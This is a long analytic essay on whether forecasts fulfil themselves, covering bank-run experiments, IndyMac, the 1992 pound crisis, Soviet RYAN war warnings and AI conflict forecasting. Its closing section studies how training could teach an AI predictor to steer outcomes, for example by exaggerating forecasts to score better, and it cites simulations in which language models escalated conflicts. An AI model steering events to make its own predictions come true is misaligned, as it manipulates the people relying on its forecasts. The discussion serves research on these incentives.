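This is direct evidence that people can react to forecasts strongly enough that either of two opposite forecasts would come true. It is equally good evidence that they often don't. The forecasts had a large effect only when players could not tell what the others would do. The alarming forecast was wrong when it was easy to keep the bank from failing, and the calm one was wrong when doing so was nearly impossible.

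The forecasts' effect also depended on their credibility. In the two groups that ended in a permanent run, players initially responded to the forecasts, but withdrawals didn't fall far enough for the early forecasts of calm to come true. By about halfway through, the players had stopped responding and kept withdrawing. Similarly, if a central bank's first reassurances fail, later ones might have no effect.

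Arifovic and Jiang probably made the forecasts more persuasive by fixing the results of the practice rounds so that every forecast came true. They did this because earlier studies had found that players needed such training before they would follow a sunspot. On the other hand, a real forecast usually contains some information about the bank, which gives people another reason to follow it. The experimental bank was also very small, with only ten players. Arifovic (2019) described a larger version with groups of 70 to 90.

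### IndyMac and the senator's letter

The collapse of IndyMac, a Californian savings bank, at first seems like the laboratory result on a large scale. On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer published a letter to the bank's regulators suggesting that the bank was close to failure. Depositors soon withdrew $100 million, and American Banker's *IndyMac* reported fears that the warning would fulfil itself. Withdrawals passed $1.3 billion within 11 business days, and the government took over the bank on 11 July. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), called the run the "immediate cause" of the closure.

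The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion and accepted that they affected when IndyMac failed, but found that the underlying cause was the unsafe way the bank had operated for years. IndyMac often lent without checking borrowers' incomes and relied on selling the loans to investors. When that market collapsed in late 2007, it was left with $10.7 billion of loans it couldn't sell. By May 2008, borrowers were at least 90 days behind on 12.2% of such loans.

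The best evidence for the inquiry's view predates the letter. In March 2008, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, estimated that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new investment to avoid failing. In addition, $12 billion of IndyMac's deposits would mature within six months, and customers could then withdraw them.

It is unclear whether an investor could have rescued IndyMac if Schumer had not released his letter. An official at the Office of Thrift Supervision told the inquiry that investors' interest faded after the letter, and named one firm that had discussed putting in about $1 billion. But the firm's managing principal told the inspector general's staff that it had never been seriously interested and that the letter had not affected its decision. The agency also had a reason to blame the letter, since it had given IndyMac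 good ratings until January 2008 and had left the bank off its list of problem banks as late as June.

Schumer also had an interest in the dispute. The New York Sun's *Schumer Denies Remarks Caused IndyMac's Failure* reports his defence that everything in the letter was already public. Even if it was, the letter could have moved depositors who already knew about the bad loans. The laboratory forecasts contained no information and still moved depositors, because each player knew that the others had seen them.

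Many depositors also had good reason to run. The FDIC insured accounts only up to $100,000, so insurance had not made depositors with more than that less responsive to warnings about the bank. The Los Angeles Times' *IndyMac's shuffle ran over depositors* reported that about 10,000 people lost a total of $270 million.

IndyMac is therefore fairly good evidence that a warning can hasten the failure of a weak bank, but poor evidence that it can destroy a sound one. The deadline in a forecast matters here, because the letter could have greatly changed the chance that IndyMac would fail by mid-July while barely changing the chance that it would fail within a year or two.

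Statistical studies of bank failures face the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers typically predict failures from measures of weakness, such as a bank's losses and the state of the local economy, and attribute the rest to panic. Arifovic and Jiang describe a 2003 study by Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason that did this for the Great Depression. Weakness explained the failures well in three of the crises, but a large part of the increase in failures in early 1933 remained unexplained. That part could be due to panic, or to weakness the researchers could not measure.

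### The fall of the pound in 1992

Currency crises can work much like bank runs, with a government's willingness to defend its exchange rate in place of a bank's cash. Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in October 1990, promising to keep the pound close to 2.95 German marks and above a floor of about 2.78. By the summer of 1992, Britain was in recession but had to keep interest rates high to support the pound, because Germany had raised its own rates to control inflation after reunification.

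On the evening of 15 September 1992, news agencies reported remarks by Helmut Schlesinger, the president of Germany's central bank, which implied that more currencies could come under pressure. The next day the Bank of England spent billions buying pounds, and the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. The pound stayed at its floor in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, and Britain left the mechanism that evening.

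An expected devaluation can help cause itself because traders want more interest to hold a currency they think will fall. Suppose they see a 20% chance that it will lose 10% of its value within a month. Their expected loss is 2%, so they will want about 2% more interest that month, or roughly 24 percentage points at an annual rate. Raising the annual interest rate from 10% to 15% adds only about 0.4% a month, enough to offset a 4% chance of such a devaluation. Once traders think a devaluation is likely, preventing it may require higher interest rates than any government would tolerate during a recession. If they think it very unlikely, the same government might be able to maintain the exchange rate for years.

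The pound is a better candidate than IndyMac for a case with two possible outcomes, because the British government could choose how much economic pain to accept to defend it. But Schlesinger's remarks don't prove that both outcomes were possible. Traders were already selling the pound heavily, and Italy had devalued the lira days earlier. Schlesinger's bank could also have supported the pound by buying it or by cutting German rates further, so traders may have taken his remarks as evidence that it would do neither. In that case, they sold partly because they had learned something true about the pound's defences, not only because they expected one another to sell.

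An AI adviser inside a central bank would create the same ambiguity if its forecast leaked. Traders who read "a 70% chance of devaluation" would learn both what the model predicted and that the bank's officials had received that forecast. They might then guess that the bank was about to stop defending the currency.

### Do official forecasts change the economy?

Official forecasters and markets respond to the same news, so a recession that follows a gloomy forecast is weak evidence that the forecast caused it. Arifovic and Jiang cite research by Gade and colleagues on political statements during the European debt crisis, from January 2009 to October 2011. When politicians used more negative words, the governments of Greece, Ireland and Portugal paid higher interest compared with Germany, and when they used more positive words, the difference was smaller. Politicians also choose gloomier words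 when the news is bad, which makes it difficult to measure how much the words themselves affected interest rates.

To isolate the effect of a forecast, researchers need forecasts that vary for reasons unrelated to the economy. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (2022), by Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems, uses such variation at the International Monetary Fund. The officials who lead the Fund's work on each country differ in how optimistic they tend to be, and they move between countries. Beaudry and Willems used these moves to estimate that excessive optimism made later recessions and debt problems more likely, plausibly because governments and firms borrow more when they expect growth.

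If this finding is right, an official growth forecast can undermine itself over several years. This is the opposite of the bank run, and it doesn't suggest that each of several forecasts would have come true. The result assumes that the Fund didn't tend to send its more optimistic forecasters to countries already heading for trouble.

### A scenario that moved share prices

In February 2026, investors had an unusually clear chance to react to a published scenario. On a Sunday that month, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay written as a memo from June 2028 and labeled "a scenario, not a prediction". *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in the scenario, AI systems have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%.

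The next day, the Dow Jones index fell 1.7%, and a fund that tracks software companies lost 5%. According to McLean's *Will AI Doom Us All?* (2026), American shares lost about $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour of trading. She noted that some of the companies whose shares fell furthest, such as Mastercard, DoorDash and the investment firm Blackstone, seemed to have little in common except that the essay mentioned them.

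This pattern is the best evidence that the essay moved prices, since a general loss of confidence would not affect those firms in particular. But it is not conclusive, because the essay's writers picked companies they thought AI would hurt. Investors who already shared that view might have sold the same shares for other reasons.

Investors had several other reasons to sell. PBS led its account of the day with new tariffs from President Trump. *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Trading Economics, 2026) linked the largest fall in the Dow, about 13% at IBM, to new coding tools from the AI company Anthropic. Fear of AI had also been moving shares before the essay appeared. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold companies they thought AI was likely to hurt. The Financial Times, quoted in Fortune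 (2026), described the market as "looking for an excuse to fall".

The usual way to separate such causes is an *event study*. Researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the rest of the market, subtract that from its actual movement, and attribute the remainder to the event. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that this gives the wrong answer when the model of normal movements is wrong, as it almost always is. The error is especially large in volatile periods, which is when forecasts of disaster attract attention. A better test of the Citrini essay's effect would compare the companies it named with companies it left out that were equally exposed to AI and tariffs.

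Even if the essay caused the whole fall, it changed share prices, not the unemployment and defaults its scenario described for 2028. To fulfil itself, the scenario would have to make companies behave differently, for example by making finance so scarce that they laid people off. The market firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, and by mid-March the software fund had risen more than 10% from its low, according to *Technology is rain* (Gouws, 2026). Such a brief fall looks more like a strong reaction that fades than a move to a second stable outcome.

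### Could AI make runs faster?

The Citrini essay could move markets only if people read it and decided to sell. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems made such decisions. In its model, each trader either runs, for example by selling assets, or stays. A crisis happens if the share of traders who run exceeds the market's resilience, θ. A trader who runs earns nothing, while one who stays pays *c* and receives *b* only if there is no crisis.

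Under the model's assumptions, a trader who cannot decide whether to run or stay treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis then equals the market's resilience, θ, so the expected gain from staying is *b*θ − *c*. This gain is zero when θ = *c*/*b*, and a crisis happens when resilience is below that level. If staying costs $4 and can bring in $10, any market with a resilience below 40% will suffer a run.

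AI changes the result in three ways.

- **Better information.** AI systems may judge the market's resilience more accurately than people do. This does not change the threshold, but it makes behaviour all-or-nothing. Just above the threshold almost nobody runs, and just below it almost everyone does.
- **Shared information.** Systems that learn from the same data and have similar designs are likely to reach similar conclusions. When public or shared information is precise enough compared with what each trader knows privately, the market can have more than one self-fulfilling outcome.
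- **Speed.** AI systems can get their money out before people can. If people who try to run succeed with probability *p*, AI systems always succeed, and a share μ of traders are AI systems, the threshold becomes θ* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

Suppose people succeed half the time. With the same costs as before, the threshold is 20% if all traders are people, 30% if half are AI systems and 40% if all are AI systems. A market that could withstand a quarter of its traders running would be safe in the first case and would collapse in the other two. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that crises could happen in minutes or hours, where they once took days or weeks.

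Better private information makes crises more abrupt, but whether one happens still depends on the market's real condition. Shared information matters most for the dispute about advisers because it can create a situation in which a forecast of either 10% or 90% would come true if issued. If several banks and a finance ministry asked copies of the same model about one lender, its answer would have much the same effect as the public message in the laboratory, even if nobody published it.

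Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is theoretical, with no estimate of how large the effects are, and it assumes that AI systems are rational maximisers, which current systems may not be. They conclude that AI could stabilise markets as well as destabilise them, depending on how severe the shock is and how well the authorities have prepared. They propose that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, monitor how firms use AI, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically.

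In the same model, an early warning can prevent a run. Suppose half the traders are AI systems and the market's resilience is 25%, below the 30% threshold. An adviser privately warns the central bank of a run, and an emergency loan raises resilience to 35%. The run does not happen, so the warning has made its own forecast false, as intended. Public statements can also help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Federal Reserve announced that its payment system was "fully operational", and Arifovic and Jiang note that people credited this with maintaining confidence.

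But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The FDIC identified IndyMac's shortage of cash about three months before Schumer's letter, and the bank's supervisor took no enforcement action until June. A more accurate forecast in March would have made little difference, because the supervisor was not acting on the one available. A rescue can also cause alarm. Depositors queued outside the British bank Northern Rock in September 2007 after learning that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Automatic lending would be faster than waiting for a committee to decide, but it could cause the same alarm. It might work best if every bank used it routinely, so that borrowing was not a sign of trouble.

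### Measuring a forecaster's influence

Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure in 2022 that could make these comparisons more exact. *Performative power* is the largest average change that a forecaster could cause in people's behaviour by changing what it announces. For N people, it is

P = max over q of (1/N) Σ E[d(z, z_q)],

where q is any announcement the forecaster could make, z is what a person does under the current announcement, z_q is what the same person would do under q, and d measures how different the two are. The sum covers all N people, and E denotes the expected value.

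Arifovic and Jiang's results give a rough estimate of the forecaster's power. Let d be 1 if a player switches between waiting and withdrawing and 0 otherwise. Replacing the calm message with the alarming one changed average withdrawals by 5.09 out of ten in the middle bank, so the forecaster's power there was at least about 0.51. It was at least 0.07 in the bank that nearly always failed and about 0.005 in the one that nearly always survived. The forecaster had the same status and used the same kind of message in each bank, so its power depended almost entirely on the depositors' situation. A government that wanted to limit an AI adviser's power over bank runs might therefore achieve more by strengthening banks than by changing the adviser.

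A forecaster can have high performative power even when only one forecast would come true. The garrison's chance of attack falls from 80% to 20% as the warning rises from 0% to 100%, so the forecaster has a great deal of power, but only one forecast is self-consistent. To find out whether several forecasts would come true, researchers would have to measure the shape of the reaction function, not just its overall effect. They would need to find two clearly different forecasts, given in comparable conditions, that each came true.

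Bank failures are too rare for a randomized experiment to measure how forecasts affect them. In the newspaper's formula, raising the forecast from 50% to 70% raises the true chance of a run by about 24 points. Researchers would need about two thousand banks in each group to distinguish that reliably from a rise of 20 points, which would mean that readers were not amplifying the forecast at all. They would also have to publish alarming forecasts about randomly chosen banks, which no regulator should allow.

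Individual depositors offer far more data. A central bank that already planned to publish its risk forecasts could randomise the hour at which different regions received them, then compare withdrawals before the news spread. It could also ask depositors, before and after they saw the forecast, how many others they expected to withdraw. This would separate people who had learned something about the bank from people who were reacting to one another, which is impossible with records of the IndyMac run and the fall of the pound. If the withdrawals that depositors expected from others rose by more than the forecast did, and actual withdrawals followed, the reaction would be steep enough to give an adviser a choice between outcomes.

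## Whether forecasts of war and unrest bring them about

Each of two armies that fear each other may prefer peace and still attack because it expects the other to, much as depositors at an uninsured bank may withdraw their money because they expect others to. There is less evidence on whether forecasts cause attacks than on whether they cause bank runs, because wars are rarer than bank failures and governments keep most forecasts of attack secret.

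### How a forecast can start a war

Suppose two states, A and B, could each destroy many of the other's missiles in a surprise attack. If neither attacks, neither loses anything. A state that attacks loses 40 on some scale of damage, because the other retaliates with whatever it has left. A state that waits while the other attacks loses 100. If A thinks B will attack with probability *q*, it expects to lose 100*q* by waiting and 40 by striking, so it strikes if *q* is above 40%, and B reasons in the same way.

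Suppose both states ask copies of the same AI system how likely war is this month, and each treats the answer as the chance that the other will attack. If the forecast is 40% or lower, neither strikes, and there is only a 5% chance of accidental war. If the forecast is higher, both strike and war is certain. Only forecasts of 5% and 100% are therefore self-consistent. A forecast of 41% would cause a war and then look too low because war had broken out.

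In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can arise even if only one state sees the forecast. Suppose B has no plan to attack A, but A's adviser privately reports a 30% chance that it will. That is too low for A to strike first, but A puts its bombers on alert as a precaution. B's satellites detect the bombers, and B raises its estimate of the chance that A will attack from 10% to 45%. That is high enough for B to strike first, so it attacks and the adviser's warning comes true.

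The threshold depends on how vulnerable each side's weapons are. If A moved its missiles to submarines that B could not find, A might lose 50 instead of 100 by waiting while B attacked, and it would strike only if it put the chance of attack above 80%. Like deposit insurance, hiding the missiles gives the reader of an alarming forecast less reason to act on it.

### Why a warning can also keep the peace

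A government that receives a warning can strike, but it can also try to deter its rival by showing that an attack would fail, or reassure its rival by showing that it has no plans to attack. The table gives invented figures for the chance of war after a government reads a forecast of 50%.

| What the government does | Rival is afraid of being attacked | Rival hopes for an easy victory |
|---|---|---|
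| Puts its forces on visible alert | 80% | 10% |
| Cancels an exercise and offers talks | 5% | 70% |

The same forecast can therefore fulfil or defeat itself, depending on how the government responds and what its rival wants. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two such situations in 1976. In his "spiral model", threats frighten a rival that wanted only security, while in his "deterrence model", concessions encourage a rival that wanted more. A government cannot tell from a forecast of 50% which situation it is in. Separate forecasts for each response would help more, if the adviser understood the rival well enough to make them.

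Fear of an imminent attack seldom seems to start a war by itself. In a 1995 study, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three such wars among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. He argued that leaders hesitate to strike first partly because appearing to be the aggressor would hurt them politically. This is good evidence against the idea that any alarming forecast will lead to war. It is less reassuring about nuclear weapons, because one exception could be catastrophic, and about slower effects, such as arms races that begin years before a war.

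### RYAN's computer model

The closest historical case of a government receiving a computer-aided forecast of attack is the Soviet programme RYAN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". The most detailed account of its computer model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials.

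The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It reportedly contained 40,000 weighted pieces of data, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date. The model combined the data into a single estimate of Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

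| Soviet power as a percentage of American power | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70% | A desirable safety margin |
| 60% | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45% | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40% | The critical threshold, below which the KGB and military chiefs would warn that they could not guarantee the country's security |

The 45% measured how close the United States was to decisive superiority, not the probability that it would attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it gained that superiority, but they had no cases against which to test the assumption because the United States had never launched a nuclear first strike against the Soviet Union. Better data on factories and missiles could have made the 45% more accurate without showing whether 45% was dangerous.

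The KGB reportedly sent the model's results to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, once a month. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that Soviet leaders found the model credible because almost all of them had trained as engineers. However, the board could not establish how much the model influenced them, and it found no evidence that they had tied the model to military plans. The board's review also contains a claim, whose source is blacked out, that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of falling below 40%. If that was true, a drop of just over five points would have led the Soviet Union to start the war that the model was meant to warn of.

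Other conditions made the Soviet Union likely to react strongly to a warning. Its military doctrine favoured striking just before an expected NATO nuclear attack. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany made this vulnerability look worse. Warsaw Pact sources put their range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach the Moscow area, but it was actually 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow.

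### How alarming reports multiplied

The KGB also used RYAN to collect signs of an attack through its officers abroad. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and that November the KGB sent instructions to its offices. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, compares the KGB's computer-aided assessment of early 1981 to a long-range weather forecast and the leadership's response to a hurricane alert.

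Fischer thinks the RYAN programme reflected the memory of June 1941, when Stalin explained away many accurate warnings of the German invasion. Through RYAN, Soviet intelligence explicitly looked for evidence of the worst case. Moscow told its London office to monitor the price of donated blood, although British donors were unpaid, and to check meatpacking plants for a mass slaughter of cattle. In the United States, KGB officers were to follow the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

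A worst-case method gives far too much weight to ordinary events, because an analyst who asks only whether the signs fit an attack ignores how rare attacks are and how often the same signs appear without one. Suppose a set of signs appears in 90% of months before an attack and in 5% of all other months, and the chance of an attack in any month is 1 in 10,000. When the signs appear, the chance of an attack is only about 0.18%, because false alarms far outnumber attacks.

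The way the KGB collected information made this worse. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer), a collection of East German intelligence files with commentaries, cites Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. He said that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more, in what he called a "vicious circle".

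By May 1986 the list had grown to 292 signs. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in a peaceful month, officers would find about 15 every month, and more as the list grew. The danger would seem to increase even if the United States did nothing different. Extra police patrols inflate recorded crime in the same way.

The programme also outlasted the danger. Monthly reports continued into 1989, after the two sides had agreed to eliminate the Pershings, and the KGB did not cancel RYAN until November 1991. A warning system that responded to the true level of risk should have become much less active by then.

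Gordievsky is an important source for this account, but he was a defector with his own view of the KGB. East German records partly support him. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general's warning in August 1984 about being deceived by the large number of signs. The general also noted that about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might not produce all the signs on the list. The list could therefore raise false alarms and also miss a real attack.

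### How dangerous was 1983?

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put its air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing in response, whereas B, in the example of the two states, attacked after such an alert. The board thought the officers had made the right decision, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

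People have disagreed ever since about whether Soviet leaders really expected an attack. American intelligence analysts dismissed their warnings of war as propaganda in estimates from May and August 1984. The board's 1990 review concluded that the fear had been genuine and that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that fought for 12 years to have the review released, regards it as proof that the scare was real. In December 1983, however, CIA analysts had judged that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon, according to a summary the archive has also published.

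A fully working RYAN warning system probably did not exist during Able Archer. In the East German files, Wolf recorded that the KGB had set up a special division for RYAN only in July 1984, and that its officers were still working out how it should operate. Schaefer and colleagues report that East Germany did not begin collecting information for RYAN in earnest until 1985. KGB officers abroad could still have sent alarming reports, and Gordievsky says that Moscow sent urgent messages about a supposed alert at American bases. But no RYAN report from November 1983 has been found.

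The evidence is strong that Soviet leaders feared an attack and made their forces readier for war. For example, before 1980 missile submarines on duty had four hours to prepare a launch, and at some point between 1982 and 1985 the navy cut this to 20 minutes. It is much less clear that RYAN caused these changes. American ships and aircraft were also approaching Soviet borders, sometimes to test Soviet defences and keep the leadership guessing. Fischer points out that these operations began in February 1981, about three months before Andropov announced RYAN. The same American behaviour may have prompted both the forecast and the military preparations.

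RYAN may have helped to prevent a war. In late 1983, a senior Soviet diplomat showed his adviser Sergei Tarasenko a secret KGB paper reporting that the United States had prepared everything for a first strike, and asked him for ways to counter the threat "not physically but politically". To deter an attack, Tarasenko and his colleagues suggested leaking word that Moscow knew about the American plans and had taken precautions. Schaefer and colleagues also think it plausible that the fears RYAN intensified contributed to Mikhail Gorbachev's later move towards disarmament.

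The board's main recommendation was that analysts separate how likely an explanation is from how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had given an 80% chance to the view that Soviet warnings were propaganda and a 20% chance to the view that they reflected real fear. If wrongly rejecting the fear explanation would do 100 units of harm and wrongly rejecting the propaganda explanation would do 5, the expected harm would be 20 units and 4 units respectively. The government should then have acted cautiously even though it thought the fear was probably not real. Analysts could have given this advice without exaggerating the 20%, whereas RYAN's worst-case method made a remote danger look likely.

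### AI conflict forecasting in 2026

Governments and international organisations use or plan to use several systems that forecast conflict. The table draws on The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*.

| System | Who runs it | What it forecasts | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Strategic Forecasting | RAND, an American think tank | Political events, such as the fall of a government | Intended for policymakers |
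| VIEWS | A team led from the Peace Research Institute Oslo | Violent conflict and its effects | The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the EU's diplomatic service |
| CAST | ACLED, a non-profit that records political violence | Organised political violence up to six months ahead | UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry |
| "Prediction hub" | The University of the German Armed Forces in Munich | Early warning of conflict, partly from satellite, drone and camera images | Will serve the German defence ministry |
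| Displacement models | The International Organisation for Migration (IOM) | How many people conflict and natural disasters will drive from their homes | The IOM publishes the forecasts |

RAND completed its system in February 2026. When The Economist asked about Iran, the system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year, higher than many experts would have said. The system had no classified intelligence, and nobody vetted the inputs or the answer, though people normally would for a government client. One forecast is weak evidence of the system's accuracy, since a 20% chance is compatible with either outcome.

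CAST's forecasts are easier to check. For July 2023, the model correctly predicted two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in the Brazilian state of Ceará, where criminal groups were already fighting. ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, says the model works well where the data are good and that past conflict is the best predictor of future conflict.

Corrado Scognamillo of the UNDP's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that his team found only three publicly available conflict-forecasting models useful, including CAST and VIEWS, and only once fighting had begun. He considered all models unreliable at predicting new conflicts, because the data often leave out what sets off a crisis. For instance, a change in how people perceive inequality may matter more than inequality itself.

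The first-strike example concerns this kind of forecast, the start of a war between states at peace. Such forecasts can do harm even when they are inaccurate, because readers act on forecasts they believe. The Soviet leadership could take RYAN seriously without any evidence that its number predicted attacks.

Some experts would rather governments did not rely on AI for these questions at all. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says she would not trust today's systems to forecast global affairs, because so much depends on human decisions. Her view is an expert opinion rather than a test result, and the systems are changing quickly.

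Most proposals for using forecasts in intelligence agencies keep a human analyst between the forecast and the decision. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasting to analysts' existing methods. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American policy organisation SCSP, proposes a platform that would simulate the world thousands of times to find ways conflict might break out. Analysts would compare its results with other evidence before reaching a conclusion.

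Human review of forecasts is a safeguard only if analysts can disagree with the system and their objections reach the person who decides. An analyst can catch an absurd forecast or ask what it assumes. RYAN's information also passed through people, including experienced officers who doubted it, but the rules required them to report the alarming signs anyway.

### Crackdowns on predicted unrest

A government can act on a forecast of unrest at home more easily than on a forecast of war, because it controls the police and its opponents are usually weaker. Scognamillo fears that predictions of unrest, well founded or not, will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. The Economist does not describe a case of this, so the danger is plausible but undocumented.

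Suppose an AI system forecasts riots in a province, and the government arrests the opposition's local leaders. The arrests might prevent a riot by leaving nobody to organise it, or cause one by angering people who would have stayed at home. The government can claim that the arrests worked if the province stays quiet, or that the forecast was right if riots break out, so neither result would show it that the arrests had been unnecessary.

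The way organisations record violence could also make a false forecast look true. ACLED's researchers track government crackdowns as well as riots and battles. If soldiers fired on a peaceful crowd in a province because a system had forecast political violence there, the shooting could count as the forecast violence. Since past conflict is the best predictor of future conflict, the system might give the province a higher risk the next month, which would give the government a reason for another crackdown.

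Suppose a province has a 10% chance of violence in any month if the government leaves it alone. A system wrongly forecasts 60%, and the government responds with a crackdown that turns violent half the time. Even if the crackdown prevents all other violence, researchers will record violence in half of the months with a crackdown. The forecast will look 10 points too high, although it was 50 points too high when the system made it.

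Forecasts can also endanger the people they describe. In the first forecast from its upgraded models, published on 1 April 2026, the IOM estimated that 304,362 people in Somalia would have to leave home by the end of June because of fighting, drought or floods. The IOM reduced the spatial resolution of the published forecast to hide the most precise locations. The Economist links this decision to the risk of drawing unwelcome attention to newly vulnerable people.

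A less detailed map makes it harder for an armed group to find a vulnerable community, but also for a local charity to know where to send food. It does not protect the community from a government that receives the detailed version privately. To reduce the risk of a crackdown, an organisation would have to consider which governments should receive a forecast at all, as well as how much detail to publish.

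### Why a successful warning looks like a mistake

If a warning leads a government to prevent an attack, the forecast will look wrong because no attack followed. Critics can then call it too pessimistic, as they did with the Covid-19 projections. This criticism is even harder to answer when the forecast is about war, because the rival will rarely admit that it planned to attack.

Suppose a defence ministry compares two warning systems that have each issued 100 warnings. The first warned only when the chance of an attack was 80%, and the army's response reduced that chance to 30%. The second warned when the chance was 30%, and the army ignored the warnings. About 30 attacks followed each set of warnings, so the ministry could not tell the systems apart by counting warnings and attacks, even though the response to the first system's warnings had prevented about 50 attacks and the second system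 had prevented none.

Retraining a good system on outcomes that its own warnings changed can make it worse. Suppose a system correctly forecasts that each of 200 garrisons has an 80% chance of being attacked if it does nothing. Half respond, which reduces their chance to 30%, and the other half ignore the warning. About 110 garrisons, or 55%, are attacked. If engineers retrain the system on the outcomes alone, it will forecast 55% the next time, because the successful responses lowered the attack rate. If commanders respond only to forecasts above 60%, all 200 garrisons will now do nothing, and about 160 will be attacked.

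If a government strikes first because a system forecast an attack by its rival, the resulting war makes the forecast look correct even if the rival would not have attacked. Retraining on such outcomes would make the system more alarmist. A system that advises governments that strike first or crack down can therefore learn to overestimate danger, while one that advises governments that defend themselves well can learn to underestimate it, because a good defense can prevent the attacks it forecasts.

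The United States never attacked, but that alone does not show that RYAN's warnings were false. The danger may have been imaginary, or Soviet preparations may have deterred an attack. Historians mostly reject the second explanation because of what American records show about American intentions, but the KGB did not have that evidence when it was judging its own warnings.

### Records that could settle the question

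The most useful missing Soviet records are the Politburo's discussions of the monthly results, the RYAN reports from November 1983 and the orders that raised the readiness of Soviet forces. If those orders cited the model or the reports, they would show that a forecast had changed military behaviour. If the Politburo barely discussed RYAN, it would be a forecast that reached a government but had little influence on it.

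For current systems, governments could keep the evidence from the start. They would need to record each forecast before anyone acted on it, who read it and when, what those readers had planned beforehand, and what they did afterwards. They would also need to record what the rival or the public could see of the response. An analyst could then at least separate the warnings that governments heeded from the ones they ignored.

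This separation would not be enough, because officials are more likely to act when they have other reasons to be worried. One solution is to compare districts with forecasts just above and just below a fixed threshold for action. Suppose a peacekeeping mission sends patrols to any district with a forecast above 50%. Districts at 49% and 51% face almost the same danger, but only those at 51% get patrols. If violence follows in 48% of the districts without patrols and 30% of those with them, the patrols have probably prevented about 18 outbreaks per hundred districts. A little over a hundred districts in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

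This method could work for systems that make frequent local forecasts, if officials kept to the threshold and did not adjust the forecasts to get the result they wanted. It could not work for nuclear war, because there are too few crises to compare.

Simulated crises could provide some evidence about AI systems that make decisions as well as forecasts. Researchers could give a language model the same crisis many times, change only the forecast of the rival's next move, and count how often the model attacked first. If it attacked much more often when told the rival was 60% likely to attack than when told 30%, it would be sensitive enough to forecasts for a false warning to be dangerous. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a simulation in which language models ran eight imaginary countries and tended to escalate, but it did not test the effect of changing a forecast. Even a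 well-designed test would show only how those models react, which may be very different from how a cabinet or a general would.

Learning from real cases is also slow. The board finished its review of the war scare more than six years after Able Archer, and the public could not read it for another 25 years. SCSP proposes continuously retraining the models on its platform. A government that retrained its forecasting system every month would do so about 75 times in the period the board took to report, and each round could introduce mistakes about which earlier warnings had been false.

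## Whether training teaches predictors to steer outcomes

A forecaster whose readers react to its forecasts could often score better by making events easier to predict, but its training may never teach it to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise a system's score, *revealed* if the training method would teach that behaviour to a capable enough system, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. In the bank-run example, the incentive to exaggerate is always present, but an AI system would learn to exaggerate only if its training revealed that incentive.

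Training usually works by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction would have reduced its error. Hudson lists four ways steering could arise even if developers don't let this process reward a model for its influence:

- The model searches among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to.
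- Something other than gradient descent selects which models survive, such as economic competition.
- A model that learned only from historical data behaves differently once it knows that its answers can affect events.
- Developers create powerful models by a method that does not rely on gradients.

### Which training methods reward steering

| Training method | Does it reward steering? |
|---|---|
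| Learning from past text | No, because the events are over |
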